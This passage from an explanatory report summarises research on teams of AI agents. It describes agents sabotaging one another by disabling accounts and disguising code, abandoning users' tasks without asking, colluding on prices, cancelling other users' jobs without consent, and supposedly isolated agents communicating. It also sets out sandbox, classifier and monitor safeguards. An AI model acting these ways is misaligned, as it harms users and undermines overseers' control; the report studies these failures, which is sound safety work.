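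Mutual critique did worse. A reviewer had to approve each module before its coder could finish it, and the researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and reviews by the project manager. None of these reliably closed the gap. A likely reason is that reviewers judge one module at a time, and eight sound modules can still form a program that misses most of the patients. But this doesn't fully explain why reviews still failed when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Making every coder responsible for overall safety didn't work either, possibly because each coder left the shared duty to the others.

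The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. Teams with a lead went back to testing the complete program and repairing it. The safety document listed the safety requirements for the whole system. The project manager wrote it before dividing the work, and every coder received a copy. Agents tested no more often with the document than without it, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder's decisions more cautious.

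Using both measures together was the most reliable choice. On the news task, this recovered 8.5 of the 12.4 points that teams lost on average, compared with 5.3 for the document alone and 1.5 for the lead alone. A named lead is therefore less dependable by itself than the sepsis results suggest.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests, such as for help evading sanctions. A model graded the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored clearly below single agents, but adding an ethics lead with authority over the team raised their scores above those of single agents. The gaps were smaller for most other models. However, many runs produced no proposal and so were not graded, including 124 of 150 single-agent runs in one condition. If some of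 those were refusals, the grades leave out the single agents' best behaviour.

### Sabotage and price-fixing

The agents in those tests had a common goal. Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 also included agents with conflicting goals. In one experiment, three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Over four hours, agents on every model tested came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

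The outcome of these conflicts depended on the model. In most of the 120 runs with Sonnet 4.6, and in most with Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the fight never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had won by force. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict peacefully with a speed contest between the three languages, but the two losing agents abandoned their users' tasks without asking anyone.

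In a pricing game, three to eight agents with equal costs sold goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched prices to the penny through a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers with equal costs would also reach the same price if they competed hard.

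Agents can also do harm together without any conflict or agreement. When a group had to share a job queue with limited capacity, its members all checked it up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Some failures became rarer in newer models, though not always because the agents cooperated better. In the game-building experiment described earlier, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, so a lead agent doesn't help with every kind of task. In another test, an agent relied on information from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied often, the Sonnet models made the right decision 62% of the time and Mythos 5 about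 85%.

Anthropic expects more varied behaviour in practice, because the agents it tested were copies of one model with nearly identical contexts. The programming conflict was also extreme, since the three tasks couldn't all succeed and the agents had enough access to lock one another out. It was inspired by something Anthropic had seen in real use, but the results don't show how often such conflicts occur. Such conflicts should be less common in a parallel mode that serves one request, unless the lead agent gives its subagents contradictory instructions.

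### Safeguards for a team of 1,000

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the precautions Anthropic took with a much larger team. One lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. It could connect only to a gateway, which passed requests to the model and to the team's shared code and database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Anthropic combined these measures because it considers no single one enough to contain a team of agents.

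Sandboxes and classifiers limit what agents do. They help less with diffusion of responsibility, where the harm comes from a check that no agent runs, because there is no command to block. In the Fermat project, an automatic grader provided that check by testing each submitted proof. A team writing hospital software would need someone to build an equivalent test of the finished program. Martin calls the Fermat project a toy experiment, and mathematics is unusually well suited to such an experiment because the proof checker leaves little room for dispute about whether the work is right.

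### One agent for each user

In a parallel mode, all the agents work for the same person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource. It compared teams of these agents in 77 scenarios with a coordinator, a single agent that handled every user's request. The table shows results for two Claude models in three of the four settings, where the team's agents could message one another.

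| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, coordinator → team | Sonnet 5, coordinator → team |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% → 30% | 32% → 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a project (share of the best possible value) | 92% → 81% | 93% → 78% |
| Full clinic calendar (urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 84% → 71% | 74% → 65% |

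In the fourth setting, which covered group food orders and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The computing budget produced something similar to diffusion of responsibility. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action during the run, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. Agents on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen had the opposite fault. They cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group score can hide conduct that the users would object to. (A Claude model judged consent, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against human ones.)

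Different failures needed different remedies. In the computing budget task, adding a lead improved results at every team size, because the lead decided which jobs mattered most. In the group order task, allowing only a lead to check out worked no better than rerunning the failed cases, because the agent placing the order often hadn't yet received a message sent to it. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% on a plain rerun.

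### Testing the team as well as the agent

A test of one agent can miss a group failure even if it measures that agent's behaviour perfectly. Suppose each of nine agents picks one of two services at random, with equal probability. If they choose independently, each service usually gets between three and six of them. If they all base the choice on the same random number, all nine pick the same service. In both cases, a test of any single agent would show it picking each service half the time.

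*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports this effect in groups of nine real agents. Two models chose each service at nearly the same rate whether the agents in a group received the same number or different numbers, but the groups' results differed markedly. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a similar problem with a shared traffic warning. It recommends testing whole populations of agents, because individually plausible responses can together produce a poor result.

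Single-agent tests can also underestimate what a team can do. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, mentioned earlier, 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws and agents working separately found 21, with only 12 appearing on both lists. Even allowing for the team's wider search, a developer who judged the model's hacking ability from the separate agents alone would have missed most of what the team found.

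A test of separate agents is valid only if the agents are actually isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another.

A developer who plans to release a team of agents therefore has to test it on the kinds of task it will do, with the same roles, channels and number of agents that customers will use.
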